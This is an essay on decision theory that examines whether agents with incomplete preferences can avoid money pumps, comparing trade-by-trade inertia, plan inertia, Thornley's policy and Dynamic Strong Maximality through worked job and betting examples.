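The results of the two main laboratory studies seem to conflict on where gaps come from. Nielsen and Rigotti trace them mostly to tastes. People who were sure of the probability of a verb reported gaps nearly as often as those who were unsure (36% and 43%), and telling people the probability made little difference. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, signs of a gap almost disappeared when there was no unknown urn. Both results could be right if many people have narrow gaps in their tastes. Such gaps may show up in a few of Nielsen and Rigotti's 50 varied questions but be too narrow for Cettolin and Riedl's steps of five percentage points to detect. An urn with completely unknown contents could then produce much wider gaps. Bewley's theorem would describe only the wider gaps, because it assumes that tastes are complete.

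A newer design could also help to separate gaps in preferences from loss aversion. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment in which people can defer some of their choices between lotteries. The outcomes are described as gains in some choices and as losses in others. If loss aversion makes people hesitate, the description should affect how often they defer.

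Outside the laboratory, Beresteanu and Rigotti look for incomplete preferences among voters in the 2018 Ohio Supreme Court elections. The order of the candidates on the ballot varies by precinct and presumably has nothing to do with which candidate people prefer. They argue that if everyone could rank the candidates, the order would not affect the result, so if it does, some voters must be unable to rank them and are choosing on some basis other than preference. In the county they studied, the order had a small but noticeable effect on their estimates of voters' preferences, and more than 20% of those who turned out did not vote in these races. The ballots did not show the candidates' parties, so many voters probably knew little about the candidates. Ballot order could also affect voters who were indifferent or who stopped reading at the first name.

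## What trade-by-trade inertia guarantees and what it misses

The earliest money-pump example dates from 1955. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three contracts, and a newly hired professor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor pays $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

The professor accepts a contract only if they strictly prefer it to the one they hold. The inertia rule requires the same thing, so it doesn't protect an agent whose preferences are cyclic. It does offer some protection to an agent with transitive preferences, such as the would-be lawyer, and we can prove how much. We'll apply the rule trade by trade, so the status quo is always whatever the agent holds when an offer arrives.

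### She never ends up worse off

Suppose that a trader makes the lawyer a series of offers, and she follows the inertia rule.

1. When she accepts an offer, at least one of her utility functions rises and none falls.
2. When she refuses an offer, they all stay where they are.
3. Each function is therefore at least as high at the end as at the beginning. So her final holding is at least as good as her first, and strictly better if she accepted anything.
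4. She never returns to an option that she has given up. Giving it up raised one of her functions, and that function would have to fall again to bring her back.

With the four jobs in our example, she can make at most two swaps, from A− to A and from A to A+. After that she refuses every offer the trader makes.

Bossert and Suzumura call this property non-deteriorating choice, and note that game theorists know it as individual rationality when the reference option is the status quo. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth pictures the agent as a committee ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee changes its order only if the change makes neither member worse off, so it never pays for a series of changes that leads back to its original order.

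The proof holds whether or not the agent can foresee the later offers. Gustafsson thinks that a money pump shows irrationality only if the victim knows the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose to a trader who knows more. The lawyer doesn't need this excuse, because as long as she knows what each option is worth to her, even a trader who knows far more about the later offers can't leave her worse off than she started.

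But an agent who refused every offer would never end up worse off either. To be a good rule, inertia must also let the agent accept enough of the improvements on offer.

### When her final holding is undominated

Now suppose the trader will make the same offers whatever she does. Then she strictly prefers none of them to her final holding, f. To see why, suppose she did strictly prefer one of them, y, to f.

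1. If she accepted y, everything she held afterwards was at least as good as y, including f. So she can't prefer y to f.
2. If she refused y, she was holding some option h at the time, and f is at least as good as h. Since she prefers y to f, by transitivity she also prefers y to h. But then she would have accepted y.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so f is undominated among all the options on offer. To get this result, the agent doesn't have to predict or remember offers, and each option only has to come up once.

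The second case depends on transitivity. Without it, someone could prefer y to z and z to h but be unable to rank y against h. If she started with h and the trader offered y and then z, she would refuse y, accept z, and end up with an option she likes less than the one she refused.

### The order of the offers

When there are several undominated options, the order of the offers can determine which one she reaches. Suppose the lawyer has no job, which scores zero on both counts, and the trader offers her A−, A, A+ and B in random order. Any of the four is better than nothing, so she accepts the first offer. If it is B, she keeps it, because she can't rank it against any of the law jobs. If it is a law job, she refuses B and eventually reaches A+. So she becomes a philosopher in 6 of the 24 orders and a lawyer in the other 18.

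This 3 to 1 ratio comes from the number of law jobs on the list, two of which she would never keep, and not from how much she likes law. If the trader added six more law jobs, each a little worse than A but better than nothing, her chance of ending up in philosophy would fall to one in ten.

A trader who controls the order of offers can, within limits, determine which career she ends up with. If her initial holding is undominated, she keeps it whatever the order. If it is dominated, the trader can lead her to any undominated option she strictly prefers to it by offering that option first. Someone who starts with A− can only end up with A+, since she will never accept B.

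In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) studies a person who works through a list in this way. She weighs each item against her current choice and keeps her current choice when she can't compare the two. Mu characterizes all the choice patterns this procedure can produce and all the preferences that could explain a given pattern. An earlier version, *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2019), presents the same procedure as a form of voting in which each new candidate faces the current winner.

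These patterns can violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Suppose the list always runs A−, B, A+, though some items may be missing, and the lawyer provisionally chooses the first item. If the list contains only B and A+, she sticks with B. If it also contains A−, she starts there, refuses B and moves up to A+. Adding a job that she doesn't end up choosing has switched her from philosophy to law, even though both of her final choices are undominated.

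An observer who knew the procedure could infer from the switch, but not from either list alone, that she has no strict preference between A+ and B. She kept B when A+ came next, so she doesn't strictly prefer A+ to B. She ended up with A+ on a list that included B, so she doesn't strictly prefer B to A+.

### Offers that depend on what she holds

So far, refusing an offer has had no effect on what comes next, but in the next two cases it does. In both, the lawyer starts with A and the trader offers her B. If she refuses, she keeps A and the trader leaves. If she accepts, the trader makes one more offer, A− in the souring tree and A+ in the sweetening tree.

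| | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| She starts with | A | A |
| First offer | B | B |
| Second offer, if she took B | A− | A+ |
| Possible results if she picks freely across gaps | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Result under inertia | A | A |

In the souring tree, the simple money pump we met earlier, someone who tosses a fair coin whenever she can't rank two options has a one in four chance of finishing with A−, whereas the inertia rule keeps her at A. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (Handfield 2013) recommends status quo maintenance as a heuristic for avoiding such suboptimal choices among goods whose values we can't compare. Handfield uses it to answer the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who argue that "better than" isn't transitive.

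In the sweetening tree, the same caution keeps her from getting a better job. She can't rank B against A, so she refuses B, and the trader never offers her A+. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because A+ was available only to someone who already held B. She ends up no worse off than she started, but accepting both trades would have given her A+, which she strictly prefers to A. So she meets the first standard of coherence we began with but fails the second.

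### Why foresight doesn't fix it

She would still keep A if she considered the whole tree instead of each offer on its own. Suppose she uses backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account now. If she held B, scoring (1, 3), and the trader offered her A+, scoring (4, 2), she would refuse because the swap would lower her second score. So she correctly predicts that accepting B would leave her with B. Her first choice is effectively still between A and B, which she can't rank, so she keeps A.

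Foresight helps if the improvement is large enough. Suppose the trader's second offer is the law job with an extra $2,000, which scores (5, 3). This is better than B on the first score and equal on the second, so she would trade B for it. She can see that B leads to a much better law job, so she takes B. Without foresight she would have refused B here too.

One might conclude that an agent with foresight can only miss out on small improvements. That is true of a tree with two offers, but a longer series of offers can make the missed improvement as large as we like. Let the trader offer B, then A+, then B+ (the philosophy job with a similar raise), then A with a $2,000 raise, and so on, with each offer open only to someone who accepted the one before. Her scores would go

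(3, 1) → (1, 3) → (4, 2) → (2, 4) → (5, 3) → …

and after ten swaps she would have the original law job with an extra $5,000, scoring (8, 6). But every swap lowers one of her scores. She knows that she would refuse the last one, so the ninth swap would leave her with a job that she can't rank against the one before it. She would therefore refuse the ninth too, and the same reasoning takes her all the way back to the first offer. She stays at (3, 1).

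An agent who picks freely could go through a similar series of trades, with each raise replaced by a cut, and finish at (−2, −4). Inertia rules out losses like this, but it can also rule out gains that are just as large.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson thinks that the gaps in people's preferences are themselves the problem. A money-pump argument, as Gustafsson defines it, is meant to show that people who violate some requirement, but are otherwise rational, would "in some possible situation" pay to keep what was already theirs, even though they knew all the offers beforehand. One such situation is enough to show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

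The souring tree is not yet a good enough case, because it doesn't force the agent to do anything. Someone who picks freely may refuse B, or accept it and keep it, and in the latter case the trader has merely exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson therefore uses this tree for a different purpose, to establish a principle of caution. The argument relies on four assumptions:

- **Single sourings.** Swapping A for B and then B for A−, when you could have kept A, violates a requirement of rationality.
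- **Rational decomposition.** If a sequence of choices violates such a requirement, and your preferences and beliefs are not themselves irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- **Decision-tree separability.** Whether a choice is irrational depends only on the parts of the tree that you can still reach.
- **Future-choice independence.** Whether a choice is irrational doesn't depend on what you will in fact choose later.

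Suppose the lawyer swaps A for B and then B for A−. By the first two assumptions, one of these swaps was irrational. By the third, it wasn't the second swap, because by then A was out of reach and she had no preference between B and A−. So it was irrational to give up A. By the fourth, this would have been irrational even if she had gone on to keep B. In general, then, it's irrational to give up an option if you could later exchange what you get for a soured version of that option, unless you would strictly prefer not to make the exchange.

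The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged the second assumption with an agent much like ours, who is undecided between two complete rankings. In our example, swapping A for B raises the second score from 1 to 3, and swapping B for A− raises the first score from 1 to 2. Each swap looks acceptable on one ranking, but the two together leave her worse off on both. So the sequence may be irrational even though neither step is. Gustafsson replies that the example relies on considering each choice in isolation. A more general reply is that if no single step is irrational, nothing would guide her away from the bad sequence at any moment when she could act. That is a reasonable worry about someone who picks freely, but an agent who follows the inertia rule has guidance at every step.

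The principle of caution tells the free picker to keep A in the souring tree. Gustafsson also defends a more general version, on which it is irrational to choose one branch over another if the first could turn out worse and couldn't turn out better, assuming no irrational choices later on. In the sweetening tree, this version tells her to accept B, since B could lead to A+, which is better than A, and can't lead to anything worse than A. So a free picker who is cautious and looks ahead avoids the loss in the souring tree and keeps the chance of getting A+ in the sweetening tree. An inertial agent does worse in the sweetening tree because her rule makes it certain that she would refuse A+.

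Gustafsson then gives a case in which this caution works against her. The case adds two jobs. B− is philosophy at a lower salary and scores (0, 2). A−− is law paying $500 less than A− and scores (1.5, −0.5). The lawyer starts with A, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gets A− | She goes on to offer 2 |
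| 2 | She gets A−− | She goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets B | She goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | She gets B− | She keeps A |

A cautious free picker reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, she can't rank A against B−, so she might take either.
2. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't leave her with anything better than B. So she would accept B.
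3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B. She can't rank these, so she might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't leave her with anything better than A−. So she accepts A−.

She has now paid for a job she could have had for free, and this time she had to pay in order to be cautious. Gustafsson adds that if small differences in money never close the gaps in her preferences, the trader can chain many such trees together and get her to pay a large sum to avoid them all. In a later paper, Gustafsson again defends the conclusion that incomplete preferences leave people open to money pumps.

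### Does the argument work against inertia?

The lawyer who follows the inertia rule keeps A. She refuses A− and A−− because they are worse than A, and she refuses B and B− because she can't rank them against A. Foresight wouldn't change this. She knows she would keep A at offer 4, so refusing B at offer 3 is safe, and she has no reason to pay to avoid the later offers.

Gustafsson anticipates this kind of reply from people who are certain how they will break ties. The argument for caution depends on whether taking B− at offer 4 would be irrational, not on the agent's beliefs about her future choices, so her certainty doesn't affect it. If inertia is only a habit, taking B− would be unwise by the habit's standards but not irrational, so by the principle of caution she should still have accepted B at offer 3.

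A defender of inertia can say instead that taking B− would be irrational, because she already has A and doesn't prefer B− to it. But this makes the rationality of her choice depend on which job she holds. If she held B− and the trader offered her A, she would have to keep B−. Gustafsson thinks that only her preferences between the options still available should guide her, and those preferences are the same in both cases.

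The dispute is about that claim, and I don't think the four-offer tree settles it. It's odd to tell someone that she must pay to avoid a choice she knows she'll handle without loss. But the defender still has to explain why holding a job should matter if it doesn't make the job any better. The best answer is probably the no-loss proof. Her preferences don't settle the choice, so she needs a policy for such cases, and if her policy is to keep what she has, no series of offers can cause her a loss.

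*Which* option she holds may be a matter of bad luck, though. Gustafsson discusses a tree, due to Peter Hammond, in which the agent first chooses between a branch offering A or B− and a branch offering B or A−. Gustafsson doesn't think this is a plausible way to exploit someone, since the trader might only end up exchanging B for a law job. But the case is harder for an inertial agent if the soured jobs become her holdings. Suppose she has no job and can sign for either A− or B− today. A− comes with the right to switch to B tomorrow, and B− comes with the right to switch to A. Both jobs are better than nothing, so she signs for one of them, and tomorrow she refuses to switch. Whichever she signs for, she ends up with a soured version of a job she could have had.

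Gustafsson also assumes symmetry of souring sensitivity. If you can't rank A against B, and still can't after a slight souring of A, then some slight souring of B must also leave you unable to rank them. The argument needs this assumption because it uses soured versions of both jobs. Gustafsson's reason for it is that such a gap involves some perplexity about how the options compare, which should work in both directions.

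We can prove symmetry for agents with a multi-utility representation. If such an agent can't rank A against B, some function u gives A the higher value and another function v gives B the higher value. If we cut B's salary by a small enough amount, v still gives B the higher value. The cut doesn't raise B's value on u, so u still gives A the higher value, and the agent still can't rank the two. The proof only requires that small enough salary cuts make small differences to v. Some options, such as never having existed, may be impossible to sour, but Gustafsson sets these aside because nobody will ever face a choice that could result in them. Symmetry is therefore not a promising place to attack the argument.

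The demand that rational preferences hold up in every possible situation is more controversial. On this view, a single bad decision tree counts against incomplete preferences, however unlikely anyone is to face it. That may be right for a theory of ideal rationality, but it is a poor basis for predicting behaviour. *There are no coherence theorems* draws this distinction when it contrasts the claim that rationality requires an axiom with the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The essay also points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they rely on substantive assumptions that may be false. To predict whether an agent will keep its preferential gaps, we would need to know which trees it is likely to face and what happens to it when it does badly in them.

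### Simple and complex environments

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, instead judges an agent's choices by whether they leave her with something worse according to her own underlying preferences. The lawyer's choices are intransitive, since she will swap A for A+ but not A for B or B for A+. This isn't a fault if it does her no harm. Mandler shows that status quo maintenance is rational in its outcomes in simple environments but not in complex ones.

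If she gets the same offers whatever she does, that is enough to guarantee that she ends up with an undominated option, as we have proved, however many offers there are. In this sense a very long list of offers is still a simple environment, while the sweetening tree is complex even though it has only two offers.

But inertia can work perfectly even when the offers depend on what she holds, as they do in the souring tree and in the four-offer tree, where accepting anything ends the series. It fails only when she could have reached an option better than her final holding, but not without making a swap she refuses. In the sweetening tree, she would get A+ if the trader also offered it at the end, whatever she held.

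It can also be hard to tell whether offers depend on what she holds. Suppose the agent from Bewley's theorem thinks the probability of E is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bookmaker offers anyone two bets at $45 each, one that pays $100 if E happens and another that pays $100 if it doesn't. She buys the bet on E only below $30 and the bet against E only below $40, so she refuses both, even though together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100.

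She cares about her whole position, so although the bookmaker's offers seem unconditional, a certain profit of $10 is one purchase away only if she has already bought one of the bets. This has the same structure as the sweetening tree, with no bets in place of A, one bet in place of B, and the certain profit in place of A+. Foresight fails for the same reason as before. If she had bought the bet on E, buying the other would mean giving up a position worth between −$15 and $15 for a certain $10, and she can't rank these.

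When each bet costs $55, the free picker can't rank either bet against its price, so she may buy both and pay $110 for a certain $100. The inertial agent again refuses both, this time correctly, because refusing avoids a sure loss of $10.

Bets, investments and insurance policies routinely combine like this, so the complex environments arise in practice as well as in philosophers' examples. An agent who considers one purchase at a time will turn down the certain $10 at the lower price. To get it, she has to judge both purchases as a single plan.

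## Choosing among whole plans and remembering refused options

In the sweetening tree, the lawyer can't rank A against B, but she strictly prefers taking B and then A+ to keeping A. So one way to repair the inertia rule is to apply it to whole plans instead of single trades.

### Plan inertia

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice she could reach. Under plan inertia, the status quo is her current plan, and she changes it only for a plan she strictly prefers. If several plans beat the current one, she picks one that no other available plan beats. Before she hears about any offers, her plan is to keep what she has.

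In the sweetening tree, the rule works like this:

1. The lawyer starts with the plan of keeping A, which scores (3, 1). Taking B and stopping there scores (1, 3), so she can't rank it against her current plan. Taking B and then A+ scores (4, 2), which is better on both counts, so she adopts this plan.
2. She swaps A for B.
3. The trader offers her A+. Her plan is to accept and end up with (4, 2), and the alternative is to keep B, with (1, 3). She doesn't strictly prefer the alternative, so she follows her plan and accepts.

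Under trade-by-trade inertia, the status quo at the last step would be B, the job she holds, so she would refuse, but plan inertia makes the status quo A+, the job her plan leads to.

In the souring tree, the available plans lead to A, B or A−. None of these is better than A, so she keeps A. She also keeps it in Gustafsson's four-offer tree, and she pays nothing to avoid the later offers.

Plan inertia also works in the other cases where trade-by-trade inertia failed. The lawyer who has to sign for a soured job before she can switch now signs with a plan to switch, and then switches. Our agent buys both of the bookmaker's bets when they cost $45 each, and neither when they cost $55 each. In the series of ten offers that alternates between philosophy and law, the lawyer could stop after nine with a philosophy job scoring (5, 7), or after ten with a law job scoring (8, 6). Both are better than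 her original job and she can't rank them, so she may plan for either.

In general, suppose that she knows all the offers in advance, that there are finitely many plans, and that she adopts one that no other plan beats. Any course of action still open to her later was part of some plan available at the start. If it led to something strictly better than her current plan does, that other plan would have beaten the one she adopted. So she finishes her plan, and no available plan would have given her anything better.

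### Never choosing worse than what she refused

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a repair in which the agent may choose freely between options she does not rank, but never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one she has already turned down.

In the souring tree, the lawyer may swap A for B. But she has then turned down A, so she can't take A− and ends with A or B. The policy also blocks Gustafsson's argument in the four-offer tree, which starts from the claim that she might take B− at the last offer. By then she has turned down B, so the policy forbids B−. It also forbids A−− at the second offer, because she has already refused A−. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, and she has no reason to accept A− instead.

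One might worry that the policy would sometimes make her take an option she likes less than one it forbids. Thornley proves that this never happens, on three assumptions:

- Her strict preferences are transitive.
- She knows in advance which trades people will offer her.
- She can use backward induction.

For the proof, suppose that she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z.

1. Suppose that X ≻ Y, so the policy forbids Y and she has to take Z.
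2. Suppose also that this goes against her preferences, because Y ≻ Z.
3. By transitivity X ≻ Z, so Y and Z are both worse than X.
4. But then she gave up X for a choice between two worse options. An agent who knows the tree and uses backward induction wouldn't have done that, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Because preference is transitive, a policy that forbids Y also forbids everything worse than Y, so a permitted option is never worse than a forbidden one. The lawyer needs foresight only to make sure that the policy leaves her something to choose. Suppose she turns down A and then B, and then has to choose between A− and B−. The policy would forbid both, so if she looks ahead, she takes B.

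The policy doesn't solve the problem in the sweetening tree on its own. When she decides whether to keep A, she hasn't yet turned down anything better, so the policy lets her keep it. If she takes B instead, she may stay there or go on to A+, so she could finish with any of the three jobs. If she combined the policy with trade-by-trade inertia, she would always finish with A. Interpreting "turned down" more broadly, so that keeping A counts as turning down A+, would amount to a new requirement that she choose an undominated plan at the outset.

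### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that includes this requirement. Petersen wanted to know whether artificial agents with incomplete preferences could avoid dominated choices, but the rule applies to any agent. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible at a given point when:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
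- no other plan that meets this condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

For an agent with transitive preferences, "strongly maximal" means undominated. The second condition breaks ties by excluding any plan that wasn't acceptable at the start if one that was acceptable is still available.

At the start of the souring tree, the plans that lead to A and B are acceptable and the plan that leads to A− isn't. If the lawyer takes B, both B and A− are undominated among the jobs that remain. But of the two, only B was acceptable at the start, so she has to keep it. Asking whether B was ever *better* than A− wouldn't exclude A−, because only A is better than A−, and A is no longer available.

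In the sweetening tree, the acceptable plans lead to B and A+. She can't keep A, because A+ is better, so she takes B and then may keep it or go on to A+.

| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-by-trade inertia | A | A |
| Plan inertia | A | A+ |
| Thornley's policy alone | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

Of these rules, only plan inertia guarantees her A+ in the sweetening tree. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality she may give up a law job and finish with a philosophy job that she can't rank against it. That isn't a loss by her own preferences, but someone who is reluctant to give up what she has for no clear improvement has a reason to favour plan inertia.

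### Suzumura consistency

Petersen's results assume Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity. It rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, so if x₁ ≿ x₂ ≿ … ≿ xₙ, then xₙ is not strictly preferred to x₁. Transitivity would also require x₁ ≿ xₙ, but Suzumura consistency allows the two to be incomparable. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they meet this condition.

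Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that an agent with gaps shouldn't have to satisfy anything stronger. The main example is a teacher who knows students' marks only within a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as no difference. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol are each clearly better than the other at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher doesn't rank them at all. But transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol.

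Suppose the teacher must now give one of the three a prize. Bob is out because Ann ranks above him. Nobody ranks above Carol, so she is undominated, but it would be odd to give her the prize when she is only as good as Bob. Bradley's rule of strong maximality first eliminates every dominated option, then eliminates anything the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated option, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. Here, only Ann is left. For finite sets of options, Bradley proves that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

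The case against transitivity is weaker than it looks. If each of two students is clearly better at one subject, it seems more natural to say that the teacher can't rank them than that they are exactly equal. If the teacher can't rank Bob and Carol, the teacher's ranking is transitive. Petersen's results hold either way, since all transitive preferences are Suzumura consistent.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

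Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. When there is no uncertainty, every agent with Suzumura consistent preferences that follows strong maximality is unexploitable, even if it considers each choice in isolation. This is a weak requirement, since an agent that picks freely across gaps also meets it, even if it finishes the souring tree with A−. Opportunism is more demanding, because an opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss and never misses a sure gain. Whether an agent is opportunistic depends partly on how it looks ahead.

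A naive chooser surveys all the plans available at each point, picks an acceptable one and sets out on it, without asking whether she will stick to it. If her only standard is that a plan be undominated, she can end up with a dominated outcome. In the souring tree, she might set out for B, survey her plans again once A is no longer available, and find that A− is now undominated. Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this. Petersen proves that if a naive chooser follows it, a plan that is acceptable now stays acceptable as she carries it out, and no plan becomes acceptable that wasn't before. When there is no uncertainty, she can therefore reach all the undominated outcomes and no others.

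A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, which requires her to predict her later choices. When she can't rank her later options, she doesn't know what to predict. Petersen adopts Wlodek Rabinowicz's solution, which splits the problem into several versions, one for each thing the chooser might do later. The chooser solves each version and then picks the solution she likes best.

Petersen finds that even this procedure doesn't guarantee opportunism with plain strong maximality, because backward induction compares options locally and strong maximality can violate set expansion. Set expansion is the condition that if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, then on a larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is. In the souring tree, the lawyer may choose either option from a menu of B and A−. If we add A, B remains acceptable but A− doesn't. However, A isn't on the menu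 when she is holding B, so a comparison at that point can't rule out A−. With Dynamic Strong Maximality instead, the same backward induction always leads to a strongly maximal outcome when there is no uncertainty.

The philosopher Edward McClennen described resolute choice in 1990. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if she wouldn't choose it again later. She never carries out a plan that was worse than another from the start, so Petersen doesn't give a formal proof for this case.

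Under uncertainty, a plan specifies what the agent will do however events turn out. Suppose the lawyer can swap A for B, after which a fair coin decides whether the trader offers A+ or A−. Accepting either offer gives her average scores of (3, 1), the same as A. Accepting A+ but refusing A− gives (2.5, 2.5). Both plans are undominated. Refusing A+ but accepting A− gives (1.5, 1.5), which is worse than the second plan on both scores. She may therefore accept A− only if she would also have accepted A+. Finishing with A− is then not a sure loss, because the same plan gave her an equal chance of A+.

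Petersen shows that a naive chooser who follows Dynamic Strong Maximality stays consistent over time in cases like this, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. This condition would fail if, for example, someone predicted her plans and chose the offers accordingly. Naive choosers with complete preferences need the same condition, but sophisticated choosers who follow the rule don't.

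These results under uncertainty assume a single probability distribution, so they cover gaps in preferences that come from tastes, like the lawyer's. They don't directly cover an agent who thinks the probability of E is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. If all trading ends before anyone learns whether E happens, we can treat each final combination of bets as an outcome and use the results for certainty. But if she learns something relevant between trades, we would need a further argument.

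### Should past options matter?

All three repairs violate decision-tree separability, because they let options that are now out of reach affect what the lawyer may choose. Gustafsson defends the principle against plan inertia, which he calls the "Conservative Approach", using the last choice in the four-offer tree. Suppose she planned to keep A and must now choose between A and B−. At the start, she didn't prefer keeping A to ending up with B−. Her only reason for rejecting B− was presumably that she could get B. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson doesn't see what would be irrational about taking B− now. Similarly, the objection to remembering refused options is that once she has swapped A for B, the chance to keep A is a sunk cost.

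The repairs also have an odd consequence. Suppose the lawyer has swapped A for B, and a friend with the same preferences has had B all along. The trader offers both of them A−. Thornley's policy and Dynamic Strong Maximality allow the friend to accept but not the lawyer, although they face the same choice.

In their defence, the repairs never require her to choose something she disprefers, unlike the use of resolute choice to defend cyclic preferences. For example, the professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and also prefers a slightly soured version of A to B. The professor has A, and the dean offers the soured A, then B, then C, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one.

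1. At the last offer, the professor would take C, since they prefer it to A.
2. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B.
3. The first offer is in effect a choice between the soured A and B, so the professor takes the soured A and has paid for a contract they already had.

A resolute professor could avoid this by refusing all three offers, but that means refusing C at the end while strictly preferring it to A. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to choose against the preferences you have at the time. The professor could instead adopt new preferences that fit the plan, but Gustafsson replies that this concedes that the old ones were at fault. Caring about sticking to plans for its own sake wouldn't help either, because having made a plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it.

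The lawyer needs none of these devices. When she gives up B for A+, or refuses to give it up for A−, she doesn't prefer the alternative. Gustafsson accepts that the criticism of choosing against one's preferences doesn't apply to plan inertia. The professor can't borrow her rule, because it requires people to follow a plan only when they don't prefer to abandon it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) also raises the question of whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. That seems a smaller problem for the lawyer, since she never has to resist something she prefers.

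The comparison with sunk costs also seems too quick. Sitting through a bad film because you paid for the ticket is a mistake because you would rather leave. In the lawyer's case, neither remaining option is worse than the other by her own preferences, so taking the past into account doesn't make her choose something she likes less. Her case shows that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and avoid dominated results without ever acting against a preference. It doesn't prove that abandoning her plan would be *irrational*, which is what Gustafsson asks for. Rabinowicz, whose 1995 work is the source of the Conservative Approach, may have wanted only the weaker claim. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz stressed only that it is rational to expect that you will follow your plan.

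### Memory, foresight and knowledge of the tree

To follow trade-by-trade inertia, the lawyer only has to compare the job she holds with the job on offer. The repairs require her to keep track of more. Under Thornley's policy, she has to remember the options she has refused, though she can forget any that is worse than another, because the better one rules out every choice that the worse one rules out. Plan inertia requires her to remember only her current plan. Dynamic Strong Maximality requires her to know which plans were acceptable at the start.

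She also has to find a good plan. If a bookmaker offers thirty bets and she can take or leave each one, there are more than a billion combinations. An agent with a single utility function can often simplify such problems by dynamic programming, which starts from the end and finds the best course for each branch separately. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that this method is at best an auxiliary tool once choices can depend on parts of the tree outside the current branch. The lawyer can still work backwards and discard any result that is worse than another in the same branch, but she may have to keep many results that she can't rank instead of a single best one.

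The burden may be lighter in some cases. Bewley showed in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* that an agent may not need detailed plans for every contingency to follow a course of action to which it prefers no other. The paper applies the theory of incomplete preferences to decisions over time and develops maxmin programming, an analogue of dynamic programming.

The most serious drawback is that she has to know which offers are coming. If she doesn't know that B leads to A+, plan inertia keeps her at A. Dynamic Strong Maximality also lets her keep A, and she may regret it later. Petersen attributes this to her ignorance rather than to the gaps in her preferences, since someone who was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

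False beliefs about the offers can do more damage. Suppose the trader promises A+ to anyone who first accepts A−. Under plan inertia, the lawyer adopts the plan of taking A− and then A+, since it beats keeping A. If the trader disappears after the first swap, she is left with a worse job than A. Trade-by-trade inertia would have protected her, because she would never have accepted A−, whatever she believed about the next offer. So under plan inertia she loses the guarantee that a better-informed trader can't make her worse off. She could allow for this risk by assigning a probability q to the trader keeping the promise. Her plan then has average scores of (2 + 2q, 2q), which beat A's (3, 1) on both counts only when q is above one half.

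## Refusing uncertain trades that would benefit every utility function on average

When offers arrive at random, an agent who applies the inertia rule to each trade separately may refuse every offer, although accepting them all would raise each of her utility functions on average. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use such cases to argue that an agent with gaps in her preferences gains by committing in advance to fill them, perhaps at random. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view in *Why Subagents?*, using the example of the committee that orders pizza.

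### The pizza contract

David and John share a pizza and have to agree on a topping. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David swap one topping for another only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John would block a swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David would block a swap of anchovy for pepperoni. A single agent with their two utility functions would make the same choices under the inertia rule.

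Now suppose a fair coin determines their situation. If it lands heads, they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. If it lands tails, they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni.

| | Heads | Tails | Average (David, John) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom (1, 2) | Anchovy (3, 1) | (2, 1.5) |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy (3, 1) | Pepperoni (2, 3) | (2.5, 2) |

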